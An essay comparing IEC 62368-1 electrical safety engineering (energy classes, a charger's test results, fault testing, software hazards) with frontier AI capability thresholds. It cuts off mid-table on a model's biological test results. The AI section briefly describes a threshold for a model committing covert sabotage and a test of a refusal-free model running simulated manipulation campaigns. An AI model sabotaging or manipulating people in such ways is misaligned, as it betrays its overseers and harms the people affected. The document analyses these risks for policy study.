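Solid safeguards that ordinary or instructed people can touch must also survive rough handling. According to the 2018 text, testers push on the case with a steady force of 100 newtons (roughly the weight of 10 kg) for products that people hold, carry or plug directly into the wall, and 250 newtons for most others. A part that only has to contain fire gets 30 newtons. Testers also drop portable products, strike most other products, and check that moulded plastic doesn't warp enough to stop protecting people. The heavier push for products that stay in place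 makes sense because people are more likely to lean on them and they skip the drop test.

Glass has its own tests, and if it breaks, it must not throw out pieces heavier than 30 grams or longer than 50 mm unless a separate sample passes a fragmentation test. Air can also be a safeguard, as long as a barrier stops people from pushing a finger or a metal object into the gap. After all these tests, every other safeguard must still be effective, and no class 3 source except PS3, which concerns only fire, may have become accessible to an ordinary or instructed person.

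Some safeguards consist of several parts, such as an earth connection with its wires, terminals and screws. IEC explained in 2011 that such a safeguard must not stop working because one part fails. If a screw on the earth wire comes loose, the wire may no longer carry enough current, so it can't be relied on.

A safety interlock automatically lowers the class of an energy source before anyone can reach it, for example by stopping a fan when someone opens the cover. An interlock that protects an ordinary person from a class 2 or 3 source, or an instructed person from a class 3 source, has to meet the requirements in a separate annex. The annex covers faults in the interlock, accidental resets, deliberate overrides and wear.

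### A 65 W charger from end to end

Waltek Testing Group tested a 112-gram charger between January and March 2026 against the European version of the 2018 edition of IEC 62368-1. The charger plugs directly into a European wall socket and can supply 20 V at 3.25 A, enough for many laptops.

Laboratories record their results on a standard form that opens with an overview of energy sources and safeguards. The blank form for the 2023 edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Test Report IS/IEC 62368-1* (2025), has the same columns and the same list of robustness tests. Slightly simplified, the charger's entries are:

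| Class and source | Body or material part | Basic | Supplementary | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES3: mains circuits | Ordinary person | – | – | Transformer, enclosure, Y-capacitor, optocoupler |
| ES1: output connector | Ordinary person | – | – | – |
| PS3: mains circuits | Enclosure | No ignition | V-0 plastic | – |
| PS3: mains circuits | Circuit board | No ignition | V-1 or better | – |
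| PS2: output circuits | USB socket | No ignition | V-1 or better | – |
| MS1: mass, edges and corners | Ordinary person | – | – | – |
| TS3: internal parts | Ordinary person | – | – | Enclosure |
| TS1: outer surface | Ordinary person | – | – | – |

The charger contains no hazardous substances or radiation sources that need an entry.

The four reinforced safeguards in the first row cover every place where the mains side comes close to something a person can touch. The transformer passes power to the output through a magnetic field, with no wire between the two sides. The optocoupler sends a control signal across as light. The Y-capacitor, which reduces electrical interference, connects the two sides but lets very little current through. The enclosure keeps the user's hand away from the mains circuits. The plug has only two pins, so there is no earth connection to protect the user if one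 of these safeguards fails.

Waltek Testing Group measured 20.18 V at the output, about a third of the ES1 limit. The current that could flow from the output through a person to earth was 0.272 mA peak, compared with an ES1 limit of about 0.7 mA peak.

The margins for fire and heat are much narrower. In the worst case, the laboratory drew 90.43 W from the 65 W charger, less than 10 W below the PS3 limit. The top of the case reached 76.2 °C in normal use, just under the 77 °C TS1 limit for plastic that people touch for up to 10 seconds. When the testers overloaded the transformer, the case reached 81.1 °C, above the TS1 limit but within the TS2 limit, and the surface was still graded TS1.

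### Taking one safeguard away

The charger's mains capacitor shows most clearly what happens when a safeguard fails. The testers measured 374 V between the mains pins while the charger was running. Resistors have to drain the capacitor once the charger is unplugged. In the discharge test, the voltage on the pins had fallen to 48 V, which is ES1. When the testers repeated the test with one resistor disconnected, they measured 96 V, which is ES2.

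A person who touched the pins after this fault might get a painful shock but shouldn't be injured. IEC counts the capacitor and its resistor together as a double safeguard.

In the 68 W charger, TÜV Rheinland measured 0 V normally and only 4 V with one resistor disconnected. The charger has four 2-megohm resistors with a combined resistance of 2 megohms, presumably in two parallel pairs. If one resistor fails, the other pair keeps draining the capacitor at half the speed. Both designs comply, but only the 68 W charger's design keeps the pins in ES1 after the fault.

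Faults in other components had even less effect. TÜV Rheinland short-circuited parts one at a time, including a diode, a capacitor and a power transistor. Each time, the fuse blew immediately or the charger switched itself off. The output fell to 0 V, and the current to earth stayed at 0.080 mA peak. The insulation between mains and output had not changed, so the shock protection didn't depend on which component failed.

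Waltek Testing Group chose to control the spread of fire. It treated all internal circuits as potential ignition sources without measuring them. The case has no openings for flames to escape through.

The testers did not remove the reinforced insulation. Every short circuit that TÜV Rheinland's report describes at the transformer joined two pins on the same side, either mains or output. That follows from IEC's definition of a single fault, but it means that the tests don't show what would happen if the insulation failed. If it did, the output could carry mains voltage, and with a two-pin plug the matching rule would require no other safeguard between that voltage and the user.

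The manufacturer therefore has to build the spare protection into the barrier itself. The transformer in Waltek Testing Group's charger has at least two layers of insulating tape, and a single layer withstood the full 4,000 V. The output winding uses wire with three layers of insulation. The form lists the transformer as one reinforced safeguard, but parts of it work much like a double safeguard.

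A more powerful charger needs more protection against fire but no extra protection against shock. TÜV Rheinland's *Test Report IEC 62368-1* (2022) covers a 125 W charger from the maker of the 68 W model, and its overview is almost the same as that model's. The output is still ES1 because the voltage is still 20 V, but it is PS3 instead of PS2. The row for equipment connected to the output therefore includes a supplementary safeguard to control the spread of fire, which the 68 W model didn't need.

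### Two safeguards, two separate failures

The matching rule assumes that two safeguards rarely fail together. IEC defines supplementary insulation as independent of the basic insulation and says that if either safeguard fails, the other becomes effective. The single fault tests introduce one initial fault at a time. IEC states the assumption directly in its rules for fixing wires: "two independent fixings will not become loose or detached at the same time".

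Some invented figures show how much it matters whether failures are independent. Suppose each of two layers of insulation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a product's life. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 1 product in a million. If instead whatever destroys the first layer also destroys the second in 1 case out of 20, both fail in about 1 product in 20,000, fifty times as many. Slightly improving each layer would offset little of that increase.

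IEC doesn't ask laboratories to calculate such probabilities. The tests deal with shared causes one at a time by exposing the safeguards to the same stress. For example, Waltek Testing Group's humidity test lasted 120 hours at 40 °C and 93% relative humidity. The drop test shakes everything in the case at once, and every safeguard still has to work afterwards. This is a good defence against damp, heat and drops, because the committee knew about these hazards and wrote tests for them.

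It helps less against a mistake in production. Both laboratories tested pre-production samples of the chargers. Two layers of tape from the same faulty roll would share the same weakness, even if the tape in the samples performed well. (Two AI safeguards built on the same model could similarly share a weakness.) Strength tests at the factory can catch some of these faults. Waltek Testing Group noted that the manufacturer should carry out these tests, but they were not part of its own work.

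The charger's enclosure protects the user from mains voltage, contains a fire and covers parts hot enough to burn. If it splits when someone steps on it, all three protections may fail together. The IEC accepts this because the matching rule applies to each source separately, and the force and drop tests make such a split unlikely. But someone who counts safeguards row by row on the form will count the same enclosure three times.

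## What energy classes do not settle: faults, software and misuse

After the laboratories had graded every source in the two chargers, they still short-circuited components one at a time to see what would happen. IEC 62368-1 therefore still depends on a list of possible failures, though not on a list of past accidents. The classes shorten that list. It also omits some failures, including almost everything that can go wrong in software.

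### The faults a tester still has to look for

Annex B of the 2018 text, which BIS reprints, sets out the fault tests. For most components, the tester connects any two leads together or disconnects any one lead, one fault at a time. The tester also blocks motors, disables parts that control temperature, and continuously runs parts designed for short bursts. Anything that breaks as a direct result counts as part of the same fault.

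During and after the fault, no part that a person can touch may exceed the class allowed for that person. Any flame inside the product must go out within 10 seconds without igniting surrounding parts. If the fault might have damaged insulation that serves as a safeguard, the insulation must pass its high-voltage test again.

A complete set of these tests would be very large. A resistor has two leads, so the tester can only short it or disconnect it. A microcontroller with 100 pins has 4,950 pairs of pins to short and 100 single pins to disconnect. A board with 1,000 two-lead components has about 2,000 single faults, which would take 1,000 hours to test at half an hour each. It has about two million pairs of faults, which helps explain why testers introduce faults one at a time.

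In its 2011 explanatory report, IEC writes that faulting every functional component would be "prohibitively time-consuming". A functional component is one that the product needs to work but that nobody relies on for safety. Engineers instead inspect the product and its circuit diagrams to pick components whose failure might lead to a shock, fire or burn. Under the 2018 text, they also look for faults that might bypass a safeguard or bring a supplementary one into operation. They can skip many components that already meet their own safety standards, such as suitable capacitors and optocouplers.

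Choosing which faults to test depends on judgement, so two laboratories could choose differently. An engineer who has seen a component burn in an earlier product will probably test that component first. Past failures therefore still influence the result, even though the class definitions don't mention them.

Fault tests can also reveal unrecognised safeguards. IEC explains that if faulting a component leads to a risk of injury, that component may itself have been a safeguard. It gives the example of two diodes in series that protect a battery from reverse charging. If one diode fails and the other still protects the battery, the pair is a double safeguard. The manufacturer may then use only the make and part number that the laboratory tested.

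### What the classes save an engineer from listing

A live mains part could hurt someone through a cracked case, a dropped paper clip or a child's finger in an opening. The main benefit of energy classes is that the designer doesn't have to list all these events or estimate how likely they are, because a class 3 source near an ordinary person needs two safeguards or a reinforced one regardless.

The fault tests also save some work because the tester doesn't have to list every reason a component might fail. A shorted transistor has much the same effect on the circuit whether heat, damp or bad soldering caused the short, so the tester can work from a list of what components can do when they fail.

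Someone still has to find every energy source in the product and every fault that could move a source into a higher class. An engineer who overlooks the regulator in the 12 V printer circuit will grade the circuit ES1 instead of ES2 and may leave it exposed.

A manufacturer can avoid part of this search by declaring a source to be class 3, because no fault can raise its class any further. But this doesn't help with parts that people have to be able to touch, such as a charger's output connector, so the search is hardest to avoid for those parts.

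Shorting and disconnecting are also extreme faults, and components can fail partially. A resistor can drift to half its value, and a capacitor can start to leak a little current. When testers grade a circuit for fire, adjusting the variable resistor covers much of this range of partial failures. The general fault list has no similar test for shock.

### New products and new rules

Ecma's engineers had complained that committees working on the older standards had to revise their rules for every new technology. If the classes had solved this problem, IEC 62368-1 would contain few rules for particular products. In fact it contains quite a number, and several concern products that the classes already covered in part:

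| Product | What the classes covered | What needed separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-cooled equipment | Voltage, heat and available power | Leaks from pressurised parts |
| Wireless chargers | The temperature of the charger's surface | Metal objects left on the charger |
| Lithium batteries | Voltage and power at the terminals | Charging voltage, current and temperature |
| Coin cells | Touching the cell | Children opening the battery compartment |

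These products all use familiar forms of energy, and the difficulty was mostly in how the energy gets out or whom it reaches. For instance, coolant can leak onto a live part, and a coin placed on a wireless charger can heat up in the charger's magnetic field. Grading the source is a good start, but it doesn't identify unfamiliar routes from the source to the body.

Rules are sometimes added to the standard late. The 2018 edition has requirements for pressurised components filled with liquid, but exempts equipment containing more than one litre. This is odd, since more liquid generally means more to leak. Presumably the committee didn't yet have suitable rules for large systems. It removed the exemption in the 2023 edition, which UL Solutions describes as the first to address such systems formally.

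The 2023 rules for wireless chargers apply only to chargers with a substantially flat surface. The committee based them on the requirements of an industry group, the Wireless Power Consortium, which was still working on other shapes, such as a sloping stand that a phone leans against. The committee also excluded equipment for wet indoor areas from the standard. It acknowledges that people use electronics there but has left the requirements for later.

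UL Solutions rates how much each change in the 2023 edition affects certification. In the clauses on general requirements, shock, fire and touch temperature, it rated five changes as significant. Two of them concern newer kinds of product, namely large liquid-cooling systems and wearables. The other three have different origins:

- The committee stopped accepting components on the strength of the two old standards.
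- It rebuilt a table of voltage surges on external cables, because engineers had found it hard to match the old one to real connections such as Ethernet.
- It gave equipment with industrial plugs five seconds instead of two to discharge its capacitors after someone unplugs it.

None of the five changes moved a class limit. This suggests that new products need new rules fairly often, but that those rules cover a particular component or route and do not change the classes. That is an improvement on having to decide whether a multimedia computer counts as a television.

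The third item also came from experience. Engineers had found the two-second limit difficult to meet for equipment racks in data centres, which often contain several sets of interference filters. The committee relaxed the limit partly because people seldom reach the plugs on those racks so quickly.

A new product can be assessed before the committee writes rules for it. Where IEC 62368-1 has no specific requirements for a technology, the 2018 text calls for safeguards at least as good as those it generally requires and includes a request to report the gap promptly. UL Solutions notes that most large liquid-cooled equipment certified to the standard already had to meet some requirements, either through this clause or through the rules for smaller systems. It expects laboratories to apply the same clause to sloping wireless chargers. The classes are especially useful here because an engineer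 can grade a new product's voltages, temperatures and moving parts immediately and spend the remaining time on whatever is unfamiliar.

Injury and recall figures would be the most direct test of whether IEC 62368-1 protects people better than the old standards did, but they would be hard to interpret. Manufacturers switched at different times over about ten years, and for three editions they could build components approved under the old standards into new products. Phones, chargers and batteries also changed a lot in that period. Some limits hardly changed, including the normal-use limits for shock, so even a perfect comparison might find only a small difference.

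### Why IEC left out functional safety

Functional safety is safety that depends on a control system, often software, working correctly. The 2018 text excludes it from the scope, except for equipment with a space large enough to fit a person's whole limb or head. For other equipment, it refers readers to IEC 61508-1, part of a general standard on functional safety.

IEC explained the exclusion in 2011. The standard covers computers that may control safety systems, so requirements for functional safety would have had to cover computer processes and software. But the committee consisted of experts in hardware safety, who had "little or no expertise" in functional safety. That is a good reason to leave the work to another committee, but the products may still need such requirements.

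The remark about computers that control safety systems also points to a limit of the method. A computer that runs railway signals could have only ES1 circuits within reach and a perfect fire enclosure, and still send two trains onto the same track. Grading the computer's own energy sources would not reveal this danger, because the energy that would kill the passengers is in the trains.

IEC 62368-1 allows some safeguards to rely on software, and its coverage of software seems to be growing slowly. A music player that measures sound dose has to lower the volume when the listener ignores a warning, and in practice software would do that. The 2023 edition has requirements for batteries that rely on electronics or software as a safeguard. The Indian adoption of that edition also refers to IEC 62061, a standard on the functional safety of machine control systems, which the 2018 adoption did not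 list.

### A fan tray that depends on software

*Developing the Dynamic Hazard-Based Safety Engineering by Introducing the Control-Oriented Model* (In Compliance Magazine, 2025) reprints a paper that won the best paper award at a 2024 IEEE symposium on product compliance. The paper's main example is a tray of cooling fans in a large network switch.

If one fan jams, the others continue to run and the switch stays cool enough. An internal short circuit in a fan is worse, because all the fans share a power line:

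1. The faulty fan shorts the shared line.
2. A protective circuit detects the short and cuts power to the whole tray, so every fan stops.
3. The temperature inside the switch rises rapidly.
4. A microcontroller reports the problem to the main processor.
5. The main processor orders the power supply to switch off.

Only one fan has failed, but the protective circuit, working as intended, stops the cooling. Preventing a fire or a burn then depends on two processors and the messages between them. The paper criticizes IEC 62368-1 for giving no guidance on how to evaluate this kind of protection.

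The single fault tests could easily miss a weakness. If the tester shorts a fan while the software is working, the switch turns itself off and passes. It also passes if the tester disables the microcontroller while the fans are running, because nothing gets hot. The danger arises when a fan shorts after the microcontroller has already frozen, perhaps months earlier, but the tests don't combine two independent faults.

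Shorting and disconnecting pins wouldn't find many software faults either. None of the 5,050 pin faults on a 100-pin microcontroller directly represents a program stuck in a loop, or a programmer's mistake in typing 95 °C instead of 59 °C. Unlike wear in a component, a software mistake is present in every copy from the start and shows up only under certain conditions.

Timing matters as well. A control system protects people only if

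T_detect + T_react < T_harm

where T_detect is the time it takes to notice the fault, T_react the time it takes to respond, and T_harm the time from the fault until something dangerous happens. Suppose the switch becomes dangerous 120 seconds after the fans stop (an invented figure). If the controller checks the fans every 10 seconds and needs 5 seconds to shut everything down, the worst case is 15 seconds, which leaves a wide margin. If someone changes the check to every three minutes to save processing time, the worst case becomes 185 seconds and the protection may come too late, although every component still works.

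The paper also argues that IEC considers time for heat and fire but largely neglects it for shock, moving parts and radiation. This is unfair about shock and sound, because the ES2 limits for single pulses depend on the pulse's duration and the sound dose is a rolling estimate over a week. But IEC 62368-1 lacks a general way to decide how quickly a control system must react.

### Software that changes a class

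The paper identifies three kinds of software that IEC 62368-1 doesn't adequately cover. The first two are safety software that isn't accessible over a public network and safety software that is. The third has no safety function but can still change the result of the safety evaluation. The paper's example of this is a remote update that changes a fan's speed.

The 50-gram fan with metal blades is MS1 at 4,000 revolutions per minute but MS3 at 6,000. If the manufacturer had it graded at the lower speed, a software update that raised the speed could move the fan up two classes after the laboratory had issued its report, without anyone opening the product.

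A simple precaution against this is to grade the fan at the highest speed its motor can reach, whatever speed the software normally requests. The same approach works for a power supply if a physical component limits its output. Grading hardware by what it can do, rather than by what software currently allows, means that much of the software doesn't have to be assessed for safety. The drawback is that the product gets a higher class and more safeguards than it needs in everyday use.

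This precaution doesn't help with the shorted fan, because the danger there arises when cooling stops. For such cases the paper proposes dynamic hazard-based safety engineering, or D-HBSE, which adds a control loop to the three-block model. The product monitors an energy source and adjusts it or switches it off before the energy can hurt anyone. D-HBSE would keep all the existing safeguards.

Engineers would assess the control loop with existing functional safety methods. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as a fire, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with the ways each component could fail and works forward to the effects. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take a function, such as speeding up a fan, and work out what would happen if the product did it too much, too little, too late or not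 at all. For hardware, they would also calculate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For software, the paper recommends a development process in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing.

This proposal is sensible, but it brings back much of what the energy classes let engineers avoid. All three methods are systematic ways of listing what might go wrong, and they can miss things. According to In Compliance Magazine, failure modes and effects analysis may not fully capture simultaneous failures or interactions between hardware and software, both of which matter in the fan tray.

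### UL's wider version

UL had already extended hazard-based safety engineering in 2010 as Applied Safety Science and Engineering Techniques (ASSET). In an In Compliance article on ASSET, Lanzisero widens all three blocks of the model. The source can be matter as well as energy, such as a toxic chemical, bacteria or a small part a child might choke on. The transfer can be away from the body, as when something cold draws heat out of it, or it can be the blocking of something the body needs, such as air. The thing harmed can be an animal, a building, the environment or a company's essential operations.

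The wider model covers far more accidents, but it loses the common scale, because engineers cannot sort a choking hazard and a polluted river into classes 1, 2 and 3 by measuring them with a meter. Lanzisero writes that the original model can forewarn of injury if engineers can quantify the source, the transfer and the body's susceptibility. Without those quantities, the three blocks are still a useful checklist for analysing an accident, but they no longer determine how many safeguards a product needs.

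ASSET also treats faults differently. Lanzisero argues that when a product relies on a protective mechanism, engineers should assume that the situation requiring it has already occurred, and count a failure of the mechanism as the single fault. For the network switch, the shorted fan would be the starting point and the frozen microcontroller would be the fault, so the tester would examine the combination that the ordinary tests skip. This seems the most useful idea in either proposal, because it needs no new theory and only a modest number of extra tests.

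Lanzisero wants evidence that a failure is reliably unlikely if its consequences would be severe. ASSET, UL's extension of the method, also includes steps to monitor products in the field and apply the findings. It thus returns to learning from incidents, as a supplement to the analysis done beforehand.

### Misuse without bad intent

IEC assumes good intent but treats careless or mistaken use separately, as "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is use the supplier didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

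In 2011, IEC considered such misuse outside the standard's scope. The equipment ranged from small handheld devices to large permanent installations, and the committee saw no common features that would let it predict how people would misuse it, so it only encouraged manufacturers to consider the problem. By 2018 the committee had changed its position, and the text that BIS reprints counts foreseeable misuse as an abnormal operating condition, which testers have to consider.

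Many of the tests for these conditions reproduce everyday mishaps. The tester hangs a sheet of card over the ventilation openings, puts the batteries in backwards, loads the wrong paper, spills liquid into the product where people refill it, or sets every control to the worst position. If people are likely to use a product on a bed, the tester covers the openings in the bottom, sides and back at the same time, and the outside must stay within the TS2 limits. The manufacturer can instead provide a warning not to cover the openings. That option looks weak, because people who put a laptop on a duvet are unlikely to be thinking about a warning in the manual.

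The requirements are generally stricter for misuse than for a failed component. All safeguards must remain effective during misuse, whereas a failed component is allowed to expose an ordinary person to pain. This makes sense because people probably block vents far more often than transistors fail. If the misuse itself breaks a component, the looser criteria apply. The bedding test is another exception because it allows a TS2 surface, which can hurt.

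The word "reasonably" leaves room for argument. Lanzisero mentions the view that all conditions are foreseeable and adds that after an incident a jury may decide what was reasonable.

### Misuse with bad intent

A careless person usually makes one mistake at a time, and the tests also simulate one mistake at a time. Someone who wants to start a fire can cover the vents, jam the fan and bridge the fuse all at once. The matching rule relies on two safeguards rarely failing at the same time by chance, so it offers little protection against someone who disables both on purpose. IEC addresses this problem only slightly, by mentioning tamper-proof screws as a possible extra safeguard around hazardous substances and radiation.

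For most electronics, the assumption of good intent costs little. A person who breaks open a charger to reach the mains gains nothing that the wall socket didn't already offer, and is the one most likely to get hurt. (People who attack the safeguards of an AI system may gain a great deal, and others may bear the harm.)

Network connections weaken the assumption even for electronics. An attacker who can change the software in a network switch doesn't need to be near it, so they won't be burned. The same attack could stop the fans in thousands of switches on the same afternoon, whereas random faults would be spread over years and places. The energy classes still describe how bad each overheated switch could get, but not how many would overheat together.

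### Leveson's objection

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises a more fundamental criticism by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Engineers usually explain an accident as a chain of events, but she argues that a chain can't adequately describe a complex process involving the whole system of people, organisations and technology. Engineers who trace the chain back to a "root cause" tend to find a technical fault or an operator's error and overlook wider causes, though knowing these could help to prevent the next accident.

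This criticism is about event chains in general, but it seems to apply to hazard-based safety engineering too, because its three-block model is a very short chain of events.

Leveson's alternative is the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) quotes Leveson's view that accidents result from "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behaviour". An engineer who uses STAMP draws the system as a set of controllers, often in a hierarchy. These can be circuits, programs, managers or regulators. Each may have a model of what it controls, and that model may be wrong. The accompanying hazard analysis method starts with the losses people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.

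In the network switch, the main processor might treat the fans as running because that was their status in the last message it received. Or one team might make the fan checks less frequent without knowing that another team had relied on the old interval. A search for faulty components would miss the second case because no component is broken. The three-block model includes the heat and the person who gets burned, but not the two teams.

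The best reply is that a limit on energy works whatever the reason for the failure. If a physical component holds a circuit to 15 W, the circuit stays within PS1 even if the software freezes or two teams misunderstand each other. The switch needs far more power than that, but its manufacturer could add a thermal cut-off that disconnects the supply at a fixed temperature without relying on software, and a fire enclosure in case the cut-off fails. Neither safeguard depends on correct information about the fans.

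Leveson would probably accept part of this reply. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Leveson holds that extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against that model, but that a redesign that eliminates a hazard reduces both risk and complexity. Keeping an energy source in class 1 is that kind of redesign.

The reply holds only if the harm comes from the product's own energy and someone can limit or contain that energy without making the product useless. A phone charger meets both conditions, and the large switch meets them with some effort. The computer that runs railway signals fails the first condition, so its safety depends on correct control, and Leveson's approach suits it much better than energy classes do.

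Leveson also thinks the probability of an accident cannot be known, which conflicts with the failure rates that D-HBSE would have engineers calculate. The energy classes mostly avoid this dispute because measuring 60 V does not require a probability. But the decision to test one fault at a time is a rough judgement about probability, and it is least reliable for software, where a single mistake can affect every safeguard that uses the same code.

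*Unsafe at any AUC* treats it as an open question whether STAMP carries over to AI systems, since their developers often specify behaviour through examples instead of written procedures. A trained model may contain no readable rule like the one that makes the switch turn itself off.

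## How AI capabilities are graded now, compared with energy classes

Several AI companies already choose safeguards by what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that names dangerous abilities and the precautions they call for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI testing organisation METR, covers twelve companies with such policies. Lawmakers have mostly started from the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure.

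### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The version in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. Slightly simplified, its four thresholds are:

| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
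| Novel chemical or biological weapons | With the model, a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on the model heavily, and its access and capacity for covert action are great enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
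| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

Only the last threshold has numerical criteria for whether a model has crossed it. "Competitive" means within a factor of five. Doubling means making two normal years' progress in one year. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in training scale, a year at double speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but other factors keep the overall rate of progress constant. The company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

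Anthropic derives its thresholds from threat models, which describe specific ways an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. For novel weapons, it considers a shortage of expertise the main obstacle, so it sets the threshold at the point where an AI model would remove that obstacle. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Early versions of the policy looked much more like energy classes, with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

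Anthropic dismantled this structure in stages. In October 2024 it stopped applying the levels to models and used them only for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it stopped defining the next level's tests in advance because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. It therefore no longer commits to following its industry recommendations if other developers don't, although it still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead.

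For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep at least its current "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers (separate AI programs that screen questions and answers), controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry on novel weapons, under which even a well-resourced attacker would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model.

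The recommendations call for a developer to make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, without prescribing particular safeguards. Anthropic found lists of controls for future models too rigid, but it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

Anthropic grades its own models. Its experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review of the report only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

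### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with a basic relevant background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human help.

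OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which AI abilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. An ability must meet all five, so one that nobody can measure stays off the main list, even if it is alarming.

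The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't set a level of assurance. This is roughly like an electrical safety standard that requires insulation but doesn't give a test voltage.

OpenAI used the higher threshold in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. This is like a manufacturer declaring a source class 3 because it can't show that the source belongs in a lower class.

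Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels. To set these levels, the company identifies foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities each would require. It runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches that level. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas, presumably to follow abilities that matter but aren't yet critical.

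The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and a stricter security standard, but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Training compute and the EU code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers often estimate this figure with the formula

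C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over it. A developer can work this out before training starts, much as an engineer can calculate a fan's class from a data sheet.

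A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

Developers can demonstrate compliance through the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, developers have to define measurable tiers, mainly by capability, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They also have to leave a safety margin and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. In effect, the EU uses compute to decide which developers have to grade their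 models and lets those developers set the tiers.

The result can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's September report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, describes an experiment in which the model ran simulated influence campaigns. A version without the usual refusals scored in the range of Anthropic's Tier 2 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores had reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

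California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. In California, the strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets thresholds for training compute and for harm, but has no rule for converting one into the other.

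President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, had already set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both compute thresholds seem to identify the largest models of their time rather than models with a known level of danger.

The laws and the companies' policies influence each other. GovAI writes that the policies served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI has since written a separate document for its legal duties but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a compliance framework alongside its policy.

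### One model and the biological weapons thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. Its system card shows how a developer turns test scores into a grade. Anthropic calls the threshold for known weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2.

The company ran five kinds of automated test. For each it had set a line above which it considers the result "notable":

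| Test | Threshold it bears on | Notable if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | At least the experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than 75% of human participants | Yes |
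| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Yes |

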